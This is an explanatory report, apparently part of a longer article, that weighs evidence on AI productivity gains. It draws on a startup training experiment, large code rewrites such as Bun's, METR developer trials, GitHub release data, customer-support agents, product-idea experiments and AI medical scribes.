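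### An experiment with 515 startups

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning directly tested the effect of learning about reorganisation. They argue that firms struggle with AI because they have to discover where in their own production it creates value, which they call the mapping problem. If they are right, showing a firm how others have reorganised should help it even without additional tools.

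Kim, Kim and Koning ran the experiment in autumn 2025, in an online training programme for startups at INSEAD, a business school. According to their public plan for the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), they first sorted the startups by continent, commercial progress and existing uses of AI. A computer then randomly assigned the startups in each category to one of two groups. The groups should therefore have been about equal in talent and ambition.

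According to *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, Antoine Buteau's summary of the paper, all the startups got about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week. The main difference was the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied standard topics such as customer profiles, while the 255 in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised around AI. These included Gamma, where a single product manager could keep releasing features without an engineering team, and FazeShift, which had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

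The startups that studied these cases did better on most measures in *Mapping AI into Production*:

| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI discovered | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of acquiring paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

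Both groups had the same tools, so this is good evidence that knowing how to reorganise has value apart from the tools themselves. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* reports that one startup built a single AI process to classify work, check compliance and price bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme without hiring technical staff. Another startup rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a sequence of AI modules.

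The effect may understate the gain from a full redesign. The experiment compares startups that attended different workshops, and some in the treatment group presumably changed little. If only half of them reorganised, the gain among those that did would be larger than the group's average.

The gain in revenue, however, is a poor measure of the gain in output. A young company that signs two customers instead of one doubles its revenue without doing twice the work. The number of completed tasks is a closer measure, and it rose by only 12%. Tasks vary in size and value, so output could have risen by much more than that, but these figures don't show how much.

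The largest revenue gains were at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical startup probably gained much less than the most successful ones. A few very successful startups can raise the average even when the rest gain nothing. For example, if 99 startups earn $1,000 each and one earns $91,000, their average is 1.9 times what it would be if all 100 earned $1,000. Kim and colleagues had also listed revenue in advance as one of several secondary outcomes, which makes a large result somewhat more likely to be luck than if revenue had been the main outcome.

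According to the trial plan, the experiment also measured demand for labour by the roles founders expected to advertise, and demand for capital by the investment they expected to need. Neither measure counts hours worked or money spent, so the experiment can't give a figure for labour productivity. One workshop case may also have influenced the founders' answers about capital. It described Ranger, a company that had used AI to delay its need for venture capital. Founders who had just studied that example might ask for less money even if their own work had not become more efficient.

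Besides teaching reorganisation, the workshops encouraged founders to build AI into their products. Customers might pay more for a product with AI even if the team that made it worked as before. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, criticises the paper for putting AI features in products and the use of AI for internal strategy into one category. This grouping makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from changes in the workflow.

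According to the same post, Kim and colleagues did not measure the quality of the work or the rate of errors. One startup had replaced a part-time designer with AI, and the post's author worries that no person was left to review the designs. The O-ring argument implies that a few serious mistakes could wipe out the value of 12% more tasks. Buteau says the experiment lasted ten weeks, which is also a short time for such mistakes to come to light. The trial plan includes checking whether the startups were still operating six months after the programme, but the paper came out in March 2026, too early for that result.

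In *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, Nordqvist (2026) warns against treating the results as a forecast for established businesses. Startups have few old systems to replace and few departments to persuade. In that respect they resemble the companies that built new factories in the 1920s, while a large insurer or bank is more like one that already owned a sound factory full of shafts. Younger manufacturing plants coped better with AI, which also suggests that older companies would gain less, at least at first.

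An earlier experiment gave entrepreneurs an AI assistant that offered business advice. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on average performance, and the results depended on how well each business was doing beforehand. The entrepreneurs and the tools differed from those in the startup programme, so the contrast can't prove that the workshops made the difference. But the experiment does show that businesses can get access to AI without a clear gain in average performance.

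### Surveys of managers

Much of the evidence on large companies comes from surveys. McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on reorganisation, asked managers about 25 practices in a survey it published in March 2025. Redesigning workflows was the practice most strongly linked to whether a company saw any effect of generative AI on its operating profit.

The reported profit gains were small. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, cites a later McKinsey survey from November 2025, in which 39% of companies reported that AI had a positive effect on operating profit. Most respondents put the effect at less than 5% of that profit. For a company that makes 10 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue, 5% would be half a cent. Most of the companies were still experimenting or running pilots, so the survey is weak evidence of what a finished redesign might earn.

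Redesign and profit could be linked even if redesign had no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are well run. Of these, 60% redesign their workflows and 60% profit from AI. Of the other 50, 20% redesign and 20% profit. Within each group, companies that redesign are no more likely to profit than those that don't. Yet across all 100 companies, 20 of the 40 that redesigned profit (50%), compared with 20 of the 60 that did not (33%). A survey of these companies would show a link between redesign and profit, but good management explains the entire difference.

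Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a company that has already made money from AI can afford a larger reorganisation. And in a survey, the manager who estimates the profit may have led the redesign. Random assignment deals with the first two problems, so one experiment on 515 startups is stronger evidence of cause than a survey of many more companies. But it doesn't remove bias from self-reporting, and the startups' founders reported much of their own progress.

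Comparisons that use company records instead of opinions still have the problem of self-selection. *AI-Native Firms*, an INSEAD working paper, finds that startups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry, at comparable valuations, or about a third more value per employee. But founders chose whether to build their companies this way, and those who did may have been more skilled or found it easier to attract investors. Valuations also reflect what investors hope a company will earn, and in a boom investors may pay extra for AI companies.

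Researchers could improve on these comparisons without an experiment by following the same companies before and after they reorganise, as Damron did with the cotton mills. That would remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as location or a long-established culture. The results would still overstate the effect of reorganising if, for example, a new chief executive reorganised the work and replaced a weak sales team in the same year.

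## How large are the measured gains in software?

Levie's range of 3 to 10 times was about software engineering, which is also where researchers have measured the effects of AI most closely. The largest documented gains come from projects that converted a whole program into another programming language. Some of these gains are tenfold or more, measured in hours of human work. Experiments and studies of large samples of developers show much smaller gains.

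### Two large rewrites

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

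Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching them, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code himself. He merged the new version once it passed every test on six platforms.

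Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year by hand. At 250 working days a year, that is 750 days of work against his 11, a 68-fold gain. But his days were probably long, and work continued after the merge. The team fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the new code went through 11 rounds of AI security review. Sumner published his account eight weeks after the merge. If one engineer had spent all eight weeks on follow-up work, the gain would be about 15-fold, and if three had, about sixfold. A rewrite by hand would have needed some follow-up too, so these two figures tend to understate the gain.

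*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where developers store and share code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the rebuild was 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast in calendar time. The gain per hour of work depends on how much the rest of the team helped. It would be roughly 6- to 11-fold if a whole team means five people and the help amounted to two more people working full time.

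Converting a program suits agents because the old program defines what the new one should do. In Liang's simulation, most of the remaining human effort went into decisions that the agent could not predict, and a faithful conversion has few of those. The work also divides easily into files that many agents can translate at once.

Tests then do much of the checking that people would otherwise do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The faults they missed were mostly in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust dropped a step from the finished program because the step was inside a check that runs only during development. A team building a new product has no old version to copy and no complete set of tests, because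 it is still deciding what the product should do.

These two projects are not a random sample of software work, or even of rewrites. Engineers write public accounts of projects that succeed, but a company has little reason to publicise a rewrite it abandoned after a month. Sumner also had unusual advantages. He had written the first version of Bun, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and gave him a model it had not yet released.

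Before AI, companies rarely attempted rewrites on this scale. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cites one at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, where around ten engineers took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines in 2021. Sumner says that his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one by one. So the rewrite was worth less to the team than 750 days of its usual work. If it was worth 200 days, Sumner produced 18 times as much value per day as usual, not 68 times. METR makes the same distinction by separately measuring AI's effect on the tasks people did before, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work.

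### The AI bill

Sumner's agents used about $165,000 worth of AI at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, as The Pragmatic Engineer assumes, three engineers would have cost $900,000, while the AI and 11 days of Sumner's time cost about $178,000. The gain is therefore fivefold per dollar, compared with 68-fold per day of work.

AI makes up 93% of that $178,000, so saving more of Sumner's time would barely raise the gain per dollar. Even if he had spent no time, the gain would have been only 5.5-fold. A tenfold gain would require cheaper AI or agents that use less of it.

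The GitHub rebuild had an AI bill of about $120,000. Assuming the same salary and the same guess of three people's time, it cost about $380,000 in all, compared with $1.5 million to $3 million for a team of five over one to two years. The gain per dollar is about 4- to 8-fold with the AI bill included, and 6- to 11-fold without it. Including the bill makes less difference here than in Sumner's project because AI was a smaller part of the total cost.

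The AI bill also matters for a claim made to Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, in November 2026. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Max Levchin, chief executive of the instalment-payment company Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made his engineers five times as productive and that the cost of developing new features had fallen by 80%.

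The two figures look like one measurement expressed in two ways. If engineers deliver five times as many features, each feature takes a fifth of the labour, a saving of 80%. That calculation leaves out the cost of AI. If Affirm spent a quarter as much on AI as on its engineers, the cost per feature would fall by 75%, and the company would get four times as many features per dollar. Levchin may have included AI spending, but then the engineers' productivity must have risen more than fivefold. Brown's article doesn't explain how Affirm measured the gain or whether the features were of similar size. The fivefold gain is still the highest figure here for a company's ordinary engineering work, since the rewrites were single projects.

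### Experiments with developers

Early experiments tested tools that suggest code as a developer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot needed 55.8% less time, so they were 2.3 times as fast. But this was one small task that didn't involve existing code or working with colleagues, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub. The effect was smaller in later field experiments in real jobs, where developers produced 26% more with AI, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

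METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

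The agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so the slowdown is no guide to their effect. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because many claims about productivity rest on similar impressions. In a later METR survey, published in May 2026, the median technical worker estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was that large.

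METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the original developers needed 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers needed 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Even a 38% reduction in time would make a developer only 1.6 times as fast.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. If that estimate was right, the experiment missed some tasks on which AI gives a tenfold gain.

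Suppose the missing tasks would take half of a developer's time by hand, and AI does them ten times as fast. If AI also cuts the time for everything else by 18%, the developer would be about 2.2 times as fast overall. That is a much larger gain than METR measured, but still far from tenfold.

Developers also often worked on something else while they waited for an agent, which made it hard to record how long a task took. METR's experiment timed each task separately, so it was poorly suited to detecting the gain Levie expects from running many agents at once.

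A few people can also gain much more than the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the same data and estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained most, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The developers who had refused to take part might have gained more.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the gain from Fable 5 over working without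 AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helped. Older measurements go out of date quickly, since a change of model alone nearly doubled the speed on this task.

### From lines of code to releases

Unlike these experiments, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, follows the work all the way to the customer, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It covers autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work through a whole task and then propose changes.

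The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did and was about equally active. They compared how the two developers' weekly activity changed, but took the non-adopter's figures from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI unnoticed. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, along with the researchers' totals for all three tools.

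| What the developer produced | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported | 1.3 times |

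A commit is a saved set of related changes. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the main version, and a release is a numbered version that people can install. The Bun rewrite added about a million lines in more than 6,000 commits, but these made up one pull request and went into one release. Users got the same tool with 128 bugs fixed and lower memory use.

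Lines of code are the worst of these measures, because agents often write longer code than a person would. Counting merged changes leaves out proposals that reviewers reject, but a corrected typo counts as much as a new feature. Releases come closest to the kind of output Levie's claim requires, though one release can contain a single bug fix or a year's work. None of these counts measures whether customers find the software useful.

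Among users of Claude Code, the number of lines of code rose to 10.8 times its previous level, while releases rose by 29%. A manager who measured productivity by lines of code could therefore report a tenfold gain despite the much smaller rise in releases. For the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI, the researchers found no clear effect on releases.

In the researchers' model, each stage combines the work from the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code. Under this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if the later stages stayed the same. Interactive agents raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help people prepare changes for review. For releases to rise tenfold, AI or a new workflow would have to speed up every later stage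 as well.

Demirer also thinks the results reflect workflows designed before AI, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. He recommends smaller teams and moving people to the last stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. His view supports Levie's condition that teams must redesign their work. But the study followed individuals who adopted a tool, whether or not their team changed anything else, so it can't show how much a redesigned team would gain.

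People tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to work more, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI, and found no lasting rise in commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Timing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large effects on code. The 20% rise in releases is less certain, because it is small and is based on the minority of developers who had already been making releases.

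The averages also give occasional developers as much weight as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 12% more commits. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A team of full-time engineers would probably resemble the most active group. CircleCI's team-level data, discussed below, better show the gap between teams.

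The totals for all three tools may be too high or too low. The researchers added up percentages from different groups of adopters, including people who started using autocomplete in 2022. They also credited autonomous agents with no releases because these agents can't publish software themselves, but the agents' code may have helped people release more. The data cover only public projects, so they miss most of the software companies build for their own use.

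The tools have also improved since. Most developers in the agent samples adopted agents in 2025, and among early users of Claude Code the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. The same study run today would probably find larger gains, especially if agents now do more of the reviewing.

Even if releases did rise by 30%, a company that spent more than 30% of its engineers' pay on AI would get fewer releases per dollar than before. For engineers paid $300,000 a year, that limit is $90,000 each a year, an amount Sumner's agents used in six days.

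### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also looked at public software releases. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. The number of new apps in Google's Play Store partly recovered after a long decline.

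Total use of the new apps didn't rise. In all three stores, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, including from better choice. That may go too far. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have received at least ten ratings. Some users may have found an app that suited them better, a benefit that total downloads would not measure.

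The cause is also uncertain. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may go unnoticed because people have limited time to try them. In either case, a team that releases ten times as many apps can't expect ten times as many users. Software that a company builds for its own staff doesn't compete for attention in an app store, so it might be worth more.

### Progress at AI companies

AI companies should be among the first to benefit, since they have the newest models and many of the people who understand them best. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code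 changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

Researchers could have become more productive even if the index held steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, they have to get more done every year to keep the same pace. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark fits the October report if AI has helped to maintain the pace. It is harder to reconcile with the report's explanation for Argon, unless he meant other models.

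METR found a speed-up at Anthropic in an 11-week investigation that ended in October, which Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

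According to the figures Kwa used, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Even though Anthropic builds the agents and uses them heavily, this increase coincided with models improving only about twice as fast. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and the pace of progress also depends on computing power.

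## Why have gains been smaller in other office work?

The largest gains in software came from rewrites, which had an old version to copy and tests to check the result, but most office work has neither.

### Code and contracts

In the CXOTalk interview, Levie gave several reasons why agents succeeded first in engineering. The work is mostly text, and AI companies have trained their models on enormous amounts of code. Engineers can connect an agent to other software themselves and switch to a better model when one appears. They can run tests to see whether a change broke anything. An engineer can usually open all of a project's code, so the engineer's agent can too.

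A contract can't be run like code, so its first real test comes when the other side sends back its "red lines", the changes it wants, and a harder one comes if somebody takes it to court. The data for office work are also harder to reach, because workers constantly have to ask for permission to use other departments' systems. Levie warns that giving agents broad access is risky too. Some companies have protected sensitive files mainly by leaving them where few people would look, and an agent could find them and show them to the wrong person.

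Mistakes can also be more serious. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Tech is in turmoil—but the rest of corporate America isn’t*, contrasts a failed software test with a miscalculated payment or a breach of regulations. He adds that people in most large companies learn how to access information by asking colleagues, which an agent can't easily do.

Suppose a software company wants to sell a hospital a three-year licence, and the salesperson asks for a contract. An AI agent can draft one in minutes if it has the template, the price and the agreed terms. But if the finance director approved a discount in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the agent will either stop to ask or, worse, fill in the standard price.

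The agent then needs to read the company's contracts with other hospitals, which are in a folder that only the legal department can open. If an administrator gives the agent access, the salesperson may learn confidential terms from another customer's contract. Someone has to decide which files the agent may read for each employee.

Next, the hospital's lawyers ask for unlimited compensation if patient data leaks. The agent can compare this demand with earlier contracts and draft a reply, but a manager has to decide how large a loss the company will risk for this sale. The hospital then takes a week to answer, and the seller can't use AI to shorten that wait. Finally, an authorised person signs. If the draft contains a mistake, the company may not discover it until data leaks two years later.

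The week of waiting doesn't take up the seller's working time, but the decisions do. If deciding, negotiating and checking take a quarter of the team's hours, instant drafting can raise its output at most fourfold.

### Customer support

Customer support should suit AI better than contracts do, because the work is in text and companies record how each conversation ends. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers as a software company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. Workers with the tool resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained little.

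That study is now mainly of historical interest because its tool used a version of GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, and a person still handled every conversation. Even so, the 14% gain is not far below the 20% rise in software releases among developers who adopted interactive coding agents. Measured by finished work, typical gains in software and support look much closer to each other than Levie's contrast between the two would suggest.

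Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tested an agent that talks to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in August 2024 with 647 support workers and about 680,000 chats. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on standard problems and handled all other chats themselves, while the other 345 worked without it. Monitoring software alerted the supervising worker when the agent had trouble, and workers could also step in without an alert.

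Chats became 3.2% shorter on average. Those that suited the agent became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, apparently because the workers switched between conversations less often.

The overall gain was small mainly because only 5.8% of chats suited the agent. If the agent had handled all of those without help, and they normally took as long as other chats, the workers would have had about 6% more time for everything else. In practice, a person had to take over nearly two thirds of the agent's chats.

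| How the agent's chat went | Share of its chats | Length compared with a similar chat handled by a person | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 points lower |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 points lower |
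| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 points lower |

The saving in labour could be larger than these figures for chat length suggest, because a worker supervising the agent does very little when it finishes a chat alone. But a failed attempt by the agent can leave the worker with a harder job. When workers took over a chat with an already frustrated customer, they wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other handovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats. The customers were also six percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem.

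Alibaba did redesign its workflow, adding supervisory duties and rules for handing over a chat. The gain was small because the redesign affected only a small share of the work. Today's models could probably handle a much larger share of the chats, which would raise the maximum gain.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, better supports Levie's argument about redesign. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked 776 of the company's professionals to develop product ideas for their own business units in a one-day online workshop. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, which is how the company usually starts developing a product.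 Experts who didn't know who had used AI graded the proposals.

| Condition | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | – |
| Pair, without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher | About the same |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher | 16.4% less |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher | 12.7% less |

If the grades followed a normal curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above about 64% of those by people working alone without AI. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an article by one of the researchers, gives the time saved as 8 to 10 minutes.

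Individuals with AI matched the quality of pairs without it. Because a pair uses two people's time, the saving in labour is much larger than 16.4%. One person with AI needed about 58% less working time than a pair without it to produce a proposal of similar quality, which works out to 2.4 times as many proposals per hour of work. Giving AI to both members of a pair saved only about 13%, so most of the potential gain came from using one person instead of two.

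However, the company might get fewer exceptional proposals if it dropped the second person. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of those from people working alone without AI. People working alone with AI had no statistically clear advantage over those without it on this measure. A company that makes most of its money from a few exceptional products might prefer to keep the pairs.

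Procter & Gamble still has to develop, test, manufacture and sell what a proposal describes, so 2.4 times as many proposals won't necessarily lead to 2.4 times as many products. The company also has an interest in the results, since it employed four of the researchers and gave money to the Harvard institute involved, though the blind grading limits how much this could have affected the scores.

The experiment, which ran from May to July 2024, tested old models. Participants had one hour of training and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o. A current agent could research the market, estimate costs and prepare several proposals at once, so a repeat of the experiment might find a much larger gain.

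### Law, consulting and banking

Field experiments with agents in law, consulting and finance are hard to find. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) comes close, and appears to report the Yale trial mentioned earlier, in which human editing cancelled the advantage of stronger models. The participants were consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. They worked on set tasks rather than in their own jobs, each with one of 13 AI models or no AI, and experienced professionals graded the results.

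Tests of agents working alone give some idea of what they could do in these professions. *APEX-Agents* (2026) consists of 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks are long and require agents to use several applications. In January 2026, the best agents completed 27.3% of the banking tasks, 25.9% of the legal tasks and 22.7% of the consulting tasks on their first attempt. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

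The success rate matters because a person has to check each attempt. Suppose a task takes a lawyer eight hours by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If one attempt in four succeeds, and the lawyer has the agent try again after each failure, the expected time is four hours, a twofold gain. At a success rate of 80%, the expected time is 1.25 hours, a 6.4-fold gain. Even an agent that never failed would give only an eightfold gain if the lawyer still checked everything. Better models could therefore bring the gain in legal work much closer to tenfold, but reaching tenfold would also require faster checking.

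### Medical notes

Large gains have been claimed outside software too. Brown reports that Erik Wexler, chief executive of the American health system Providence, told the Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that AI transcription tools were saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. These tools, known as AI scribes, record an appointment and draft the medical note, which the physician then checks.

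Trials have found much smaller average savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or neither for two months. Physicians with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear change. Both groups used the tools in only about a third of visits, so full use might save more time.

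Another randomised trial, with 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin, found a saving of 30 minutes a day, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) in what appears to be the same trial.

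The largest comparison covers about 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes and 6,770 who didn't, at five American hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, a 10% reduction. Most of the clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Healthcare Dive, a news site, reports a larger saving in primary care, of nearly 27 minutes a day.

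If 16 minutes is 10% of documentation time, these clinicians spent about 160 minutes a day on documentation. Saving two hours would remove three quarters of that, and four hours is more than the total. So Wexler's figure can't be typical, but it could be true of a few physicians with exceptionally heavy paperwork.

Providence's own research also found smaller gains. In a small trial described by TechTarget, Providence picked 24 family clinicians from more than 100 who were struggling with documentation. Those with a scribe spent 29 fewer minutes a day on notes after hours. Providence later studied more than 1,500 of its clinicians, using records up to March 2025, and described the reduction in documentation as "modest" when it announced the results. The tools have probably improved since then, but Wexler gave no newer measurements.

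Clinicians who spend less time on notes have also seen few extra patients. Scribe users in the five-hospital study saw half a patient more per week, which added $167 a month in revenue per clinician. At Providence, clinicians billed for more services per patient without seeing more patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*.

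Clinicians may spend some of the time they save on the patients they already have. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) used observers to time nine clinicians in Singapore. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. The clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%. Patients may value the extra eye contact, but a count of visits doesn't measure it.

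Levie's explanation doesn't fit AI scribes very well. An AI scribe records the whole conversation, so it has most of the data it needs, and a physician who was in the room can check the note fairly quickly. The gain is small mainly because writing notes is a limited part of the job. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that writing notes by hand took up 36.3% of the time in simulated appointments. Eliminating that work would let a clinician see at most 1.6 times as many patients.

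### What better models can and can't fix

Better models should help most where the agent isn't good enough. In Alibaba's experiment, 44% of the agent's chats went to a person because the problem was beyond its abilities, and that share should fall as models improve. Office workers will also need less technical skill if agents can set up their own connections to other software. It is harder to predict whether customers will still dislike the agent. They gave low ratings even to chats it finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is its communication style, which a newer model might improve.

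Data access is partly a technical problem. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, described large, old companies as full of systems that still need connecting, and said that AI "doesn't help to integrate anything", according to Lichtenberg. His view of AI now looks too pessimistic, because if agents can translate half a million lines of code in 11 days, they can presumably help write software that links two databases.

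An agent can't open a file it lacks permission to read or look up a decision that nobody recorded. Levie advises companies to write down final decisions where agents can find them, and to place engineers in business departments to move data and change workflows. He also warns against giving an agent access to everything, because too much information can lead it to the wrong answer and create a security risk. Companies could start on all of this with the models they already have.

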